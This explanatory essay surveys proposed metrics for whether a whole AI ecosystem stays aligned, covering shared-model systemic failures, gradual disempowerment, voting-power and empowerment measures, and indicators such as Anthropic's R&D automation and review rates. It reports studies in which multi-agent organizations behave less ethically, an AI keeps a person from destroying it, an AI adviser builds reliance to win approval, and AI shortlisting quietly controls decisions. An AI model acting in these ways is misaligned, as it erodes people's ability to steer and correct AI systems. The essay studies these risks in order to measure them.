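# How to Measure Whether an AI Ecosystem Is Well Aligned

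## What a metric for a whole AI ecosystem has to capture

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human intentions or values. Most of its methods apply to one system at a time. A developer trains a model, tests it, and decides whether it behaves well enough to release. Once released, the model operates alongside many others, and the effects on people depend on their combined behaviour. An *AI ecosystem* is the AI systems in use, together with the people, companies and institutions that build, run, use or are affected by them. *Ecosystem-level alignment* is the degree to which the combined behaviour of an AI ecosystem serves human interests and stays open to human correction.

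A *metric* is a defined procedure that turns observations into a number or a grade. Developers have many metrics for single models, such as accuracy on a set of exam questions or the rate at which a model refuses dangerous requests. For whole ecosystems there are only candidate metrics, which mostly concern four things: how much influence people keep over outcomes, how well people and institutions correct errors together, how different the AI systems are from one another, and how well the ecosystem withstands failures that affect many systems at once.

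### Three lenders and ten applicants

Suppose three lenders each buy a different credit-scoring model. Each lender tests its model on past cases, finds that it wrongly rejects 20% of the people who would have repaid, and considers that acceptable. Ten creditworthy people then apply to all three lenders. If the models all reject the same two people, those two cannot borrow anywhere. If each model rejects a different two, all ten people can get a loan. Every model has a 20% error rate in both cases, so testing the models one at a time cannot distinguish the two cases. This example is adapted from one about hiring in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), which uses the term *systemic failure* for when every available system fails the same person.

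If the three models err independently, the chance that all of them wrongly refuse a given creditworthy applicant is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or one in 125. If they err on exactly the same people, it is one in five. The number of people shut out by every lender can therefore differ 25-fold with the same individual test results, and it can be zero if the errors never overlap. Telling these cases apart requires the joint record of decisions, a table with one row per applicant and one column per lender. A systemic failure is a row in which every entry is a failure, but a single-model test covers only one column, and no lender in the example holds the whole table. Buying better models doesn't reliably help either. Toups and colleagues found that when one commercial model improved, the gains rarely reached people whom all the other models had failed.

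Shared models exist in practice. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) studied applicants screened by one vendor's software and found 42 models in use at more than one company, though very few applicants were screened by the same model twice.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) raises a serious objection to the example. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten end up jobless whatever software the employers use, and a shared algorithm changes which ten. Hedden and Raghavan grant that sharing an algorithm does shut more people out if every firm accepts anyone above a fixed score. Consumer lending seems closer to that case, since a lender can often approve one more good applicant without turning another away. So the example holds for that kind of lending but doesn't automatically carry over to hiring or university places. Judging whether it applies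 requires knowing whether the number of places is fixed, which is a fact about the market that no test of a model includes.

### When the systems work together

The lenders' models never interact. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that do. Each agent was a language model with an assigned role, and the agents in an "organization" emailed one another or passed software tickets around. The researchers, several of them at the AI company Anthropic, gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to organizations built from the same model. Ten tasks were to write business proposals in situations like those where US federal agencies had taken action against real companies. One of these was to raise a regional bank's profits, which echoes a discriminatory-lending case against Countrywide Financial. The other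 two tasks were to write software. On average, the organizations did better on the business goal and worse on ethics, which for the proposals meant adherence to Anthropic's published rules for its models' behaviour.

With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than organizations of agents on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of that gap came from single agents refusing the job outright, but 2.27 points remained after the researchers removed every refusal. The transcripts show one way this gap arises: when some agents in an organization declined to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. A single-model test would count those refusals as good behaviour, but they changed very little about what the organization produced.

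Shen and colleagues make a narrower claim than their title might suggest, which is only that realistic scenarios exist in which this happens. A language model did most of the grading. Human annotators who rated 74 of the proposals agreed with it only moderately (a correlation of 0.57), though they found the same gap. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reviews this experiment and several similar ones and concludes that alignment does not generally "compose", meaning that someone has to establish it again at each level, from model to group to society. Großmann also concedes that none of the experiments showed the individual agents to be perfectly aligned. The experiments do support the weaker claim that good results for each agent don't guarantee good results for the group, so the group has to be measured separately.

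### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a harm that might never produce an incident a person can point to, such as a refused applicant or a bad proposal.

Their argument starts by observing that economies, states and cultures give people a fair amount of what they want, though they don't claim that these systems are just or satisfy everyone. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. It is also partly because these systems have needed people. Firms need workers, so wages flow to households, and household spending, about 70% of GDP in the United States, steers what firms produce. Governments need taxpayers, which gives them a reason to keep the population productive and reasonably content. Police forces and armies consist of people who can refuse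 an order. If AI systems come to do this work better and more cheaply, economies, states and cultures will need people less and have less reason to serve them.

The closest precedent is the *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on its citizens' taxes. Such states tend to be less responsive to their citizens. The precedent is only partial, because even a rentier state needs human officials and soldiers.

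A company that replaces its analysts with AI and a ministry that automates its casework may contribute to this drift even if both get exactly what they asked for. Kulveit and colleagues say explicitly that the drift can occur while each AI system follows its own local specification. They also expect losses in one area to spread to others. For example, companies that profit from automation can spend the profits on lobbying for rules that allow more of it.

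*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) faults gradual scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI development continues without people ever challenging the systems. Kulveit and colleagues' answer is that competition puts anyone who holds back at a disadvantage, and that the political means of resistance also erode. But this is an argument about incentives, and there is little data to test it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, notes how little empirical work exists on the question, and its own measurements cover individual users but not institutions. One could in principle observe whether people push back and whether doing so still changes anything, which gives even those who doubt the scenario a good reason to want a metric.

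Kulveit and colleagues call for research into "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to maintain human values and agency within systems that mix people and AI. They suggest indicators for the economy, culture and politics, but admit that "we lack external reference points" for many of the systems one would like to measure. For example, there is no record of a fully aligned economy to compare the present one with, whereas a lender can compare its model's forecasts with who actually repaid.

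### Four questions

In the absence of a reference point, one can still ask about particular ways for the whole to go wrong. The four criteria, put as questions, are these:

- **Human influence.** Would outcomes change if people wanted something different? The harm is that people keep their votes, offices and signatures while decisions stop responding to them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the end point as formal authority that persists after effective influence has disappeared.
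- **Collective error correction.** When an AI system gets something wrong, can people and institutions detect it, contest it, stop it and undo it? *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that safety-critical fields stay safe because they preserve ways to report mistakes and recover from them. Where those ways decay, even a modest error rate can do lasting damage to an institution.
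- **Diversity.** How different are the AI systems from one another, above all in which cases they get wrong? The harm is the applicant with nowhere else to go.
- **Resilience.** When a failure strikes many systems at once, how much keeps working, and how quickly does the rest recover? The harm is a breakdown that spreads through something the systems share. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, made societal resilience one of its four main areas because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

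Diversity and resilience are different criteria, though they are easy to confuse. Three different credit models that run on one cloud provider will all fail when the provider does. Running copies of a single model on three providers would keep the service available during that outage, but every copy would still refuse the same people. The criteria can also conflict. Hedden and Raghavan note that a single shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and remove, because hiring outcomes then trace back to one ranking. Greater diversity could therefore make errors harder to correct.

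There are alternatives to these four questions. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) proposes judging AI by measures of human well-being, which is presumably what people care about. But the gradual disempowerment argument includes a long phase in which people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, and a well-being measure could show no problem throughout that phase. The four questions, in turn, would not detect a case where people keep all their influence but use it badly.

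Großmann raises a deeper objection, that human values are too varied and changeable to serve as a fixed target, and that AI systems may alter the values by which people later judge them. The question about human influence avoids some of this objection, because it asks only whether outcomes would follow if people's wants changed, not what people *should* want. But it doesn't address the possibility that AI systems shape those wants, in which case outcomes might match them very closely even though people aren't steering the outcomes.

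### From a number to a judgement

A metric on its own describes a state, for example that 4% of creditworthy applicants got no loan from any lender last year. A *success criterion* adds a threshold, such as requiring that the figure stay below 1%. The data don't determine the threshold. If lenders' errors were independent, 0.8% of creditworthy applicants would be shut out by coincidence, but a society might reasonably tolerate more or less than that. A threshold for human influence is harder to set, since Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points beyond which people lose that influence as an open research question.

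There is also no accepted set of metrics to attach thresholds to. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) write in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that no widely accepted metrics exist for the erosion of human decision-making. They propose some based on which groups can settle a decision, and recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as military applications, with the levels depending on the area. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) found in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* that no existing simulation environment explicitly addressed misalignment between agents, and called for dedicated metrics and test environments. A year later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still classed risk management for multi-agent systems as ongoing research.

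So anyone who wants to measure an ecosystem has to choose among untested candidates, and three tests help with the choice.

*Validity* is the degree to which a metric measures what it is meant to measure. Validity is a problem here because most of the metrics rely on a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for what one wants to know. For example, a count of human sign-offs doesn't measure human influence if the reviewers approve whatever the AI system proposes. Toups and colleagues describe a less obvious failure. The number of people whom every model fails rises whenever the models become less accurate, so by itself it may mostly reflect accuracy. They correct for this by comparing it with the number expected if the models' errors were independent.

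*Gaming* a metric means improving its value without improving what it is meant to measure, and a good metric makes this difficult. For example, the number of AI vendors in a market fails as a measure of diversity if three lenders can raise it by buying the same underlying model under three brand names.

A metric is *actionable* if someone has the data, a threshold for acting and the power to act. For example, the share of creditworthy applicants whom every lender turns down is not actionable if each lender sees only its own refusals and no regulator is allowed to collect the data from all of them. Even if that metric were valid and very hard to game, it would not help the two people in the example get a loan.

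## Formal definitions of human influence

A record of past decisions can't show whether outcomes would change if people wanted something different, because that situation usually doesn't occur. Formal definitions therefore use a description of the decision that specifies who has to agree, what a person could bring about, or what a person could still secure if an AI system gave them bad advice.

### Who can settle a decision

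Moon and Boudreaux build their model on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision. Its basic unit is the *decisive coalition*, a group whose agreement settles a matter whatever everyone else wants. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three or more members form a decisive coalition. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if it stops being decisive when any one member leaves, so the committee's minimal coalitions are the groups of exactly three.

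Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking three properties of these coalitions over time. The *distribution* of decisive coalitions is which groups can settle which decisions. The *size* of the minimal coalitions is how many members must agree to settle a decision. Their *composition* is how many of those members are people and how many are AI systems.

In the model, people lose influence in three ways. In *human disenfranchisement*, fewer people take part in decisions, for example because a bank automates loan decisions that a panel used to make. In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems join the group that decides. In *AI agenda control*, AI systems don't take part in the final choice but shape which options reach the people who make it.

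The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, so everyone outside it could change their mind about everything without changing any outcome. If the coalition has only one member, that member is a dictator. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) defines a dictator, for decisions taken in turns, as someone who can bring about whichever alternative they like from the start of the process. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux explains why people might not get out of such a state. The AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI systems from many institutions at once would be costly.

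But having a single minimal coalition isn't by itself a sign of disempowerment. A five-person committee that requires unanimity also has exactly one, made up of all five members. One has to know who is in the coalition and which of the people affected are not.

### Five people and two AI votes

In the committee of five people who decide by majority, any three people form a minimal coalition, so there are 10 minimal coalitions, all of them human. If two AI systems also get a vote each and a decision requires four votes out of seven, there are 35 minimal coalitions: 5 consist of four people, 20 of three people and one AI system, and 10 of two people and both AI systems. Only 5 of the 35, or 14%, are all human.

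A *voting-power index* gives a very different figure for the same committee. In the best-known one, the Shapley-Shubik index, members join a coalition one at a time in random order. The member whose arrival makes the coalition decisive is *pivotal*, and a member's voting power is the share of all possible orders in which they are pivotal. The seven members have equal votes, so each is pivotal in one-seventh of the orders, and the five people together hold 5/7 of the voting power, or 71%.

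Both figures are correct. The 14% is the share of minimal coalitions that need no AI system's agreement, and the 71% is how often a person would cast the deciding vote. But the 14% depends heavily on the size of the committee. With ten people, four AI systems and a threshold of eight votes, the all-human share falls to 1.5% (45 of 3,003). The AI systems still hold the same proportion of the votes, and the human share on the Shapley-Shubik index is still 71%. A comparison of all-human shares between a small board and a parliament would therefore mostly reflect their difference in size.

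The index treats every order of joining as equally likely, which is doubtful for two copies of the same model. If the two AI systems in the committee of seven always vote together, they act as one member with two votes. That member is pivotal when it joins third or fourth out of six, which happens a third of the time, so the human share of voting power falls from 71% to 67%. But the all-human share of minimal coalitions rises from 14% to 33%, because only 15 minimal coalitions remain and the same 5 are all human. A regulator who tracked only that share would wrongly conclude that people had gained influence.

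Composition can be summarised in other ways. The average proportion of people in a minimal coalition, for instance, falls from 71% to 67% in this case, as we would want. So "composition" isn't strictly a metric until someone specifies how to summarise it. The example also shows that we can't work out how much influence people have without knowing how similarly the AI systems behave, which the diversity criterion covers.

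None of these shares measures human disenfranchisement. If the original committee shrinks from five people to three, with no AI votes, every minimal coalition is still human and people still hold all the voting power, although the minimal coalitions shrink from three members to two. Human influence can also become concentrated without any change in the human share. If the chair of the seven-member committee can tell both AI systems how to vote, people arguably hold 100% of the voting power again, but the chair alone holds 60% of it and the other four people hold 10% each.

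### When an AI system only chooses the options

Suppose instead that the AI systems have no vote. The five people have to decide where to build a waste plant, and an AI system narrows ten possible sites down to two. There are still 10 minimal coalitions of three people each, and people still hold all the voting power. These numbers would be the same even if all five people preferred one of the eight sites the AI system left out. If the AI system always paired one company's site with an obviously unsuitable one, it would settle every decision, and the metrics would still show complete human control.

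This is a failure of validity, because the numbers measure who can choose among the available options, while human influence also depends on how those options were selected. One could repair the definition by requiring that a decisive coalition be able to obtain any of the ten original sites. No group of people would then be decisive for the eight missing sites, so the measure would show the loss of influence. But this requires a list of the sites the AI system left out. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible" because people never learn of the excluded options. A log of the shortlisting would help identify sites the system considered and rejected, but not sites it never considered.

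Two other approaches don't count votes. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) models people and AI agents as a network where a link means one party's output influences another. Its Collective Autonomy Index multiplies each AI agent's autonomy score by the agent's number of outgoing links, as a fraction of the largest number any AI agent has, and averages the results. The index registers the shortlisting system's influence on all five voters, but it would be just as high if the system influenced only one, because a lone AI agent always has the largest number of links.

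*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer et al., 2026) treats a deployed AI system as the decision rule rather than as a voter. It models the system as a *social choice function*, which takes people's preferences as input and produces a decision. One can then change the preferences and check whether the decision changes too. For the waste plant, one would give the system different sets of residents' preferences and see whether the two shortlisted sites change. This is very close to testing whether outcomes would change if people wanted something different. It doesn't require a list of the excluded sites, but it does require permission to run the system on invented cases. The paper offers a conceptual framework and doesn't test it empirically.

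### What a person could bring about

Coalition metrics only apply to decisions with a fixed set of members and a rule, whereas *empowerment* metrics apply to anyone who can act. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the original version in 2005, defining empowerment as the *channel capacity* from an agent's actions to later states of the world. This is the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of action can transmit to those states. If a person can reliably bring about four distinguishable outcomes, their empowerment is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no answers pick out one of four. With two outcomes it is 1 bit, and if every action leads to the same outcome it is zero.

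This measure responds to agenda control. An official who can choose among ten sites has 3.3 bits of empowerment, but only 1 bit after an AI system has cut the list to two. However, the official would still have 3.3 bits if the ten sites were neighbouring plots that nobody had reason to tell apart. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of the ability to attain goals, and they build a metric that has one.

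Heitzig and Potham define a goal as any set of states of the world that a person might want. For each goal, they calculate the probability that the person would attain it if they tried, with a discount for delay, given a model of how people behave and what the AI system does. They then square these probabilities, add them up over all possible goals and take the logarithm to base 2. (The exponent is adjustable, but they argue that 2 is a natural choice.) Someone who can attain any one of four goals for certain has 2 bits of power, as in the older measure. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1 and the person has 0 bits, the same as someone with a single certain outcome. This is intentional, since they think a choice between two certain outcomes gives a person more power than a choice between two coin tosses.

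The metric also accounts for human error. A person might pick the option they want 88% of the time when offered two, and make more mistakes as the list grows. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, this person has the most power with about six options, and barely more with twenty than with two, but channel capacity keeps rising with every option added.

The metric includes all the goals people might have, regardless of what they actually want. Heitzig and Potham designed it this way because people's goals change and are hard to infer. This partly answers Großmann's objection that human values are too changeable to serve as a target. It also means that an AI system doesn't increase someone's power on this metric by persuading them to want what they are going to get anyway.

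### Adding up over people and time

Judging an ecosystem means combining many people's power into one number, which involves value judgements. Heitzig and Potham assign each person a penalty that shrinks as their power grows. In the simplest case, the penalty halves with each bit of power, so a person with no choice has a penalty of 1, a person with 1 bit has 1/2, and a person with 2 bits has 1/4. They add up the penalties and take the negative base-2 logarithm of the total, so a smaller total penalty means more aggregate power.

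Two people with 1 bit each have a total penalty of 1 and an aggregate power of 0. If one of them loses their only bit and the other goes up to 10 bits, the total penalty rises slightly above 1 and aggregate power falls a little, even though they now have 10 bits between them instead of 2. A steeper penalty protects the weakest even more. If each bit divides a person's penalty by eight instead of two, no gain to seven other people with 1 bit each, however large, makes up for one person's fall from 1 bit to 0. Heitzig and Potham derive the shape of the formula from a list of axioms, but the axioms don't determine how steep the penalty is. They admit that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme and defend it as a kind of minimal individual right.

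The formula is awkward for tracking a country over decades. If everyone has the same power, doubling the population lowers aggregate power by exactly 1 bit, although nobody has become less powerful. Averaging the penalties instead of adding them would fix this, but it would break the axiom that adding an all-powerful person leaves the aggregate unchanged. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, when the metric covers very large groups.

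Aggregation over time works in much the same way. Each future moment gets a penalty that is larger when people have less power, and later moments count for less. The penalties along each possible future are added up, and the final figure is a negative logarithm of the average over possible futures, with another adjustable exponent for how much uncertainty matters. A period of very low power therefore lowers the figure more than an equally large rise in another period raises it. In principle, this method suits gradual disempowerment well, because if delegating a task today will remove options in ten years, the figure falls today, provided that the model predicts the loss.

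### Advice that people are free to ignore

Heitzig and Potham calculate what people can attain given how they expect the AI system to behave. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, calculates what a person can still guarantee no matter how the AI system behaves. The paper considers one person and an AI adviser that can only talk. Such an adviser can still take abilities away from people, even though they can always ignore it. In Oberman's example, a driver uses an assistant for directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the route alone.

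In the model, the person follows the advice in some fraction of rounds, written ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. This reliance changes from one round to the next:

*new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)*

η is how strongly the adviser's message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 1% and reliance doesn't fade, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice 63% of the time after 100 messages.

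The person's power at any point is the best result they can secure against the worst possible advice, at their current level of reliance. Oberman's *disempowerment index* compares what the person could have achieved alone at the outset with what they can achieve now. It has three parts:

- The *displacement term* is the value lost because past advice has already steered the person into a worse situation.
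- The *channel term* is the value that the person could still achieve alone from here but can no longer guarantee, because they would follow bad advice some of the time.
- A credit, which reduces the index, is the difference between what the actual adviser allows the person to achieve and what the worst possible adviser would.

Suppose a person working alone would get the right result in every round, and now follows advice in 40% of rounds. The worst possible adviser would cause a wrong result in all of those rounds, so the channel term is 0.4 per round. If the actual adviser always recommends what the person would have chosen alone, the credit is also 0.4 and the index is zero. But if a software update turns the adviser into the worst possible one, the index rises to 0.4 even though the person's habits haven't changed. So it makes sense to report the channel term separately, as a measure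 of exposure.

Oberman also shows that an adviser may have an incentive to build reliance. The model assumes that people who rely on an adviser more also rate it more highly, so an adviser that maximises approval can gain by giving up a little approval now for more reliance later. In one numerical example, the best strategy never builds reliance if conversations last at most 15 rounds, but does if they last 16. With no limit on length, the same formulas imply that the adviser spends 64 rounds building reliance and stops when the person follows about 47% of its advice. A measurement taken at launch therefore gives no useful upper bound on later losses. Checking messages one by one doesn't help either, because no single message can shift behaviour by more than the person's current reliance. The model is deliberately simple, and whether real assistants behave this way is an empirical question.

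### Delegation, unused influence and real institutions

People can hand a task to an AI system without necessarily losing influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that they may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A good definition of influence should distinguish a tax office that can take back its casework within a week from one where nobody knows how to do it anymore.

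Coalition counts don't distinguish the two offices when applied only to everyday decisions, because the AI system settles the cases in both. They do better when also applied to the decision to take the work back. In the committee of seven, the 14% figure is much less worrying if any three of the five people can remove the AI votes.

Delegation creates a different problem for empowerment metrics. They count power exercised through an AI system as the person's own for as long as the system is expected to cooperate. Heitzig and Potham analyse a case in which an AI system acts to increase a person's power as measured by their metric. In most versions of the case, the system lets the person pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because the person would permanently lose its help. A metric that gives people a higher score when they can't get rid of an AI system is measuring something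 other than human control. Heitzig and Potham suggest correcting for dependence by assuming a small chance that the system will start to act randomly or against human power.

Oberman's index handles delegation better because it credits a helpful adviser while still showing the exposure in the channel term. However, it compares the person with their initial unaided ability and assumes this ability stays the same. Oberman acknowledges that the index doesn't account for skills fading with disuse. The model also excludes changes in what people want and people who use advice to form a better plan of their own.

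All of these definitions count influence that people have but don't use, which is an advantage over only observing behaviour. But a board that approves every AI recommendation has the same voting power whether it agrees with them or has stopped reading them, so voting power can't distinguish the two cases. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how broad the AI system's authority is. A falling override rate, though, could mean either better recommendations or less checking. One way to find out would be to insert some recommendations known to be wrong and count how many the board accepts, which would give a rough estimate of Oberman's ε.

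Coalition metrics are the easiest to compute for a real institution, because statutes and bylaws often specify who has to agree. *AuthorityLens* (2026) derives minimal coalitions from the permissions in systems of AI agents. It does this separately for each state the system can be in, because a party that can act alone in one state may need a second party's participation in another. Emergency powers can similarly change who has to agree in a government. The rules don't record informal influence, such as that of an adviser whose drafts the board always signs.

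Empowerment metrics require a model of everything the people in an institution could do and what would happen as a result. Heitzig and Potham have analysed only small, stylised cases so far and plan to develop methods for larger ones. They also warn that a convenient choice of goals or an inaccurate model could lead to "wishful thinking", which matters a great deal if the institution being assessed supplies the model.

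Oberman's index covers one person and one adviser, and Oberman says that its guarantees don't extend to a whole society. Adding up the results for many people wouldn't produce an ecosystem metric. If ten thousand officials each follow an adviser 40% of the time, the total is the same whether they share one adviser or each have a different one, but they are much more likely to all make the same mistake on the same day if they share one.

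## Statistics and usage records on human influence

Few institutions could supply the model that an empowerment metric requires, and few would let outsiders run their AI systems on invented cases. Statistics and usage records are easier to obtain because governments and companies already collect many of them for other reasons. For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the shares of GDP that go to labour and to AI, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest the proportion of widely consumed content that people create, and for politics, the complexity of legislation.

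Most of these indicators track how much AI systems do. They measure human influence only if people lose influence as AI systems do more, which isn't always true.

### Labour's share and AI's share of GDP

The labour share is the part of GDP that pays for work. Statistical offices publish it regularly, and Kulveit and colleagues report that the American figure has stayed at around 60% for over a century. A large and lasting fall would suggest that the economy depends less on people, which is the starting premise of the gradual disempowerment argument.

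The labour share would be weaker evidence about influence. It can fall without any AI, for instance when companies gain enough market power to raise prices faster than wages. Households can also keep their spending power after their wages fall if they own shares or receive benefits, as Kulveit and colleagues think possible in the milder version of their scenario. And a warehouse worker who carries out an AI system's instructions adds as much to the labour share as an equally paid worker who plans the warehouse's work.

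Kulveit and colleagues also want to measure AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital. National accounts have no such category, and it isn't obvious how to define one. Suppose a firm that produces 100 units of value pays 60 in wages, then replaces half its staff with an AI service that costs 20. The AI share could be 20%, which is what the firm pays for the service, or 30%, which is what it used to pay the staff it replaced. If competition later cuts the price of the service to 5, the first measure falls to 5% although the AI system still does the same work. That would make it a poor warning sign, because cheaper AI gives firms more reason to replace people.

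### Decisions, spending, content and laws

Measuring the fraction of corporate decisions that AI systems make requires listing the decisions and identifying who made each one. Counting only final choices would miss agenda control, as coalition metrics do.

Records of spending *on* AI are fairly easy to find. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that gave its developers AI coding tools without a budget limit. The company's spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. But Kulveit and colleagues' indicator concerns money that AI systems spend themselves, as when a purchasing agent orders supplies. The price of an AI system doesn't show how much it spends, since an expensive coding tool may be unable to buy anything and a cheap purchasing agent could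 place very large orders. A bank could mark the payments that agents start, but someone would still have to decide whether a payment counts as supervised when a person has only set a monthly limit.

Public code is probably the easiest content to check for AI authorship. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude Code accounts for 4.5% of all public commits (saved changes) on the code-sharing site GitHub, or 2.6 million a week. Such a count only works if the tool leaves a trace. An article pasted from a chatbot usually has none, so surveys of the wider web have to rely on detection software. If AI systems wrote 10% of articles, and the software recognised 90% of those but also flagged 5% of the human ones, the measured AI share would be 13.5%.

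The indicator also concerns *widely consumed* content, so it has to give more weight to a popular site than to a million unread pages. Even a perfect count would not show who selects what people read. If people wrote every article but an AI system decided which ones each reader saw, the indicator would still be 100% human.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest using the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether people can understand the law. Legislation is public, so anyone can count its words and cross-references. However, tax codes were hard to read long before AI, and AI makes complexity a less reliable proxy. An AI system could draft a short, clear law with effects that no legislator foresaw, or help citizens follow a long one. A more direct test would ask legislators what a bill does just before they vote on it.

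### Who does the work at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic published a more detailed measure of its own work, the R&D Automation Index. It grades the company's AI research and development on a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, while at AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" when work reaches AL4.

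Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the 90% as work on which Claude collaborates with staff, but according to Mint, that figure includes the 26% that Claude leads.

Anthropic's own models assigned the grades, using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. The records could also understate what people contribute, since a decision two researchers make over lunch isn't recorded in Slack. It is also difficult to get calibrated answers by surveying the researchers, as METR, a non-profit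 that evaluates AI models, warns in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to come from grading errors alone. But Claude's share can rise because the total number of tasks grows. If people lead 100 tasks and Claude then takes on 35 extra tasks that nobody had time for, Claude's share goes from zero to 26% while people lead as many tasks as before. Anthropic would have to publish the number of tasks at each level, as well as the percentages, to show whether Claude is replacing people or adding work.

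The index also depends heavily on what "supervises" means. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second automated system checks transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, of which about 50 go to people. Business Today reports that this system flags one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies that people receive roughly one in every one to two million through this route.

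Staff also read their own agents' work as part of the job, so they see far more than those 50 transcripts. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the agents employees worked with interactively were running six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the work week. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports from the same research that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, and that the proportion of sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

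The waiting time suggests that people still control what happens next far more than a six-to-one ratio would imply, but it doesn't show how much they read before they reply. A task stays at AL4 whether its supervisor checks every line or glances at the summary, so supervision could become much less thorough without changing the index.

### A share of work is not a share of influence

The share of code that AI writes is a simpler figure and is even weaker evidence about control. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. A headline in The Decoder puts the share at over 90%. These figures depend on what counts as written by Claude, for example whether a function still counts after an engineer has rewritten half of it.

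Even an exact figure for the share of work done by AI would not show how much control people have. Compilers, which translate programs into instructions for the processor, produce nearly all of those instructions, but few people would say that programmers have lost control of their software. Programmers decide what the program should do, and they can usually tell when it does something else. In the waste-plant example, the AI system did very little of the work but could still determine the outcome through its shortlist.

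So a rising AI share means a loss of influence only if people also stop deciding what they want or stop noticing when they don't get it. Comparing AI coding tools to compilers understates the second risk, because a compiler follows exact rules while a coding agent has to interpret a request, so it matters whether people check the result.

The study by He and colleagues has unusually good records on that. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company they studied set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A *pull request* is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before someone *merges* it into the product. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, and the average active developer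 submitted 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the baseline of 21.2 in early 2025.

Human review fell while the usual signs of quality hardly moved. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the share that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. Anyone who saw only the merge and reversal figures could miss the drop in human review.

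Total pull requests also more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The table converts the shares into approximate counts, using the study's rounded figures and starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

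Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes that no colleague reviewed grew ninefold. The first figure is relevant to reviewers' effort and the second to what gets into the product. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the amount of unreviewed code probably grew more than ninefold.

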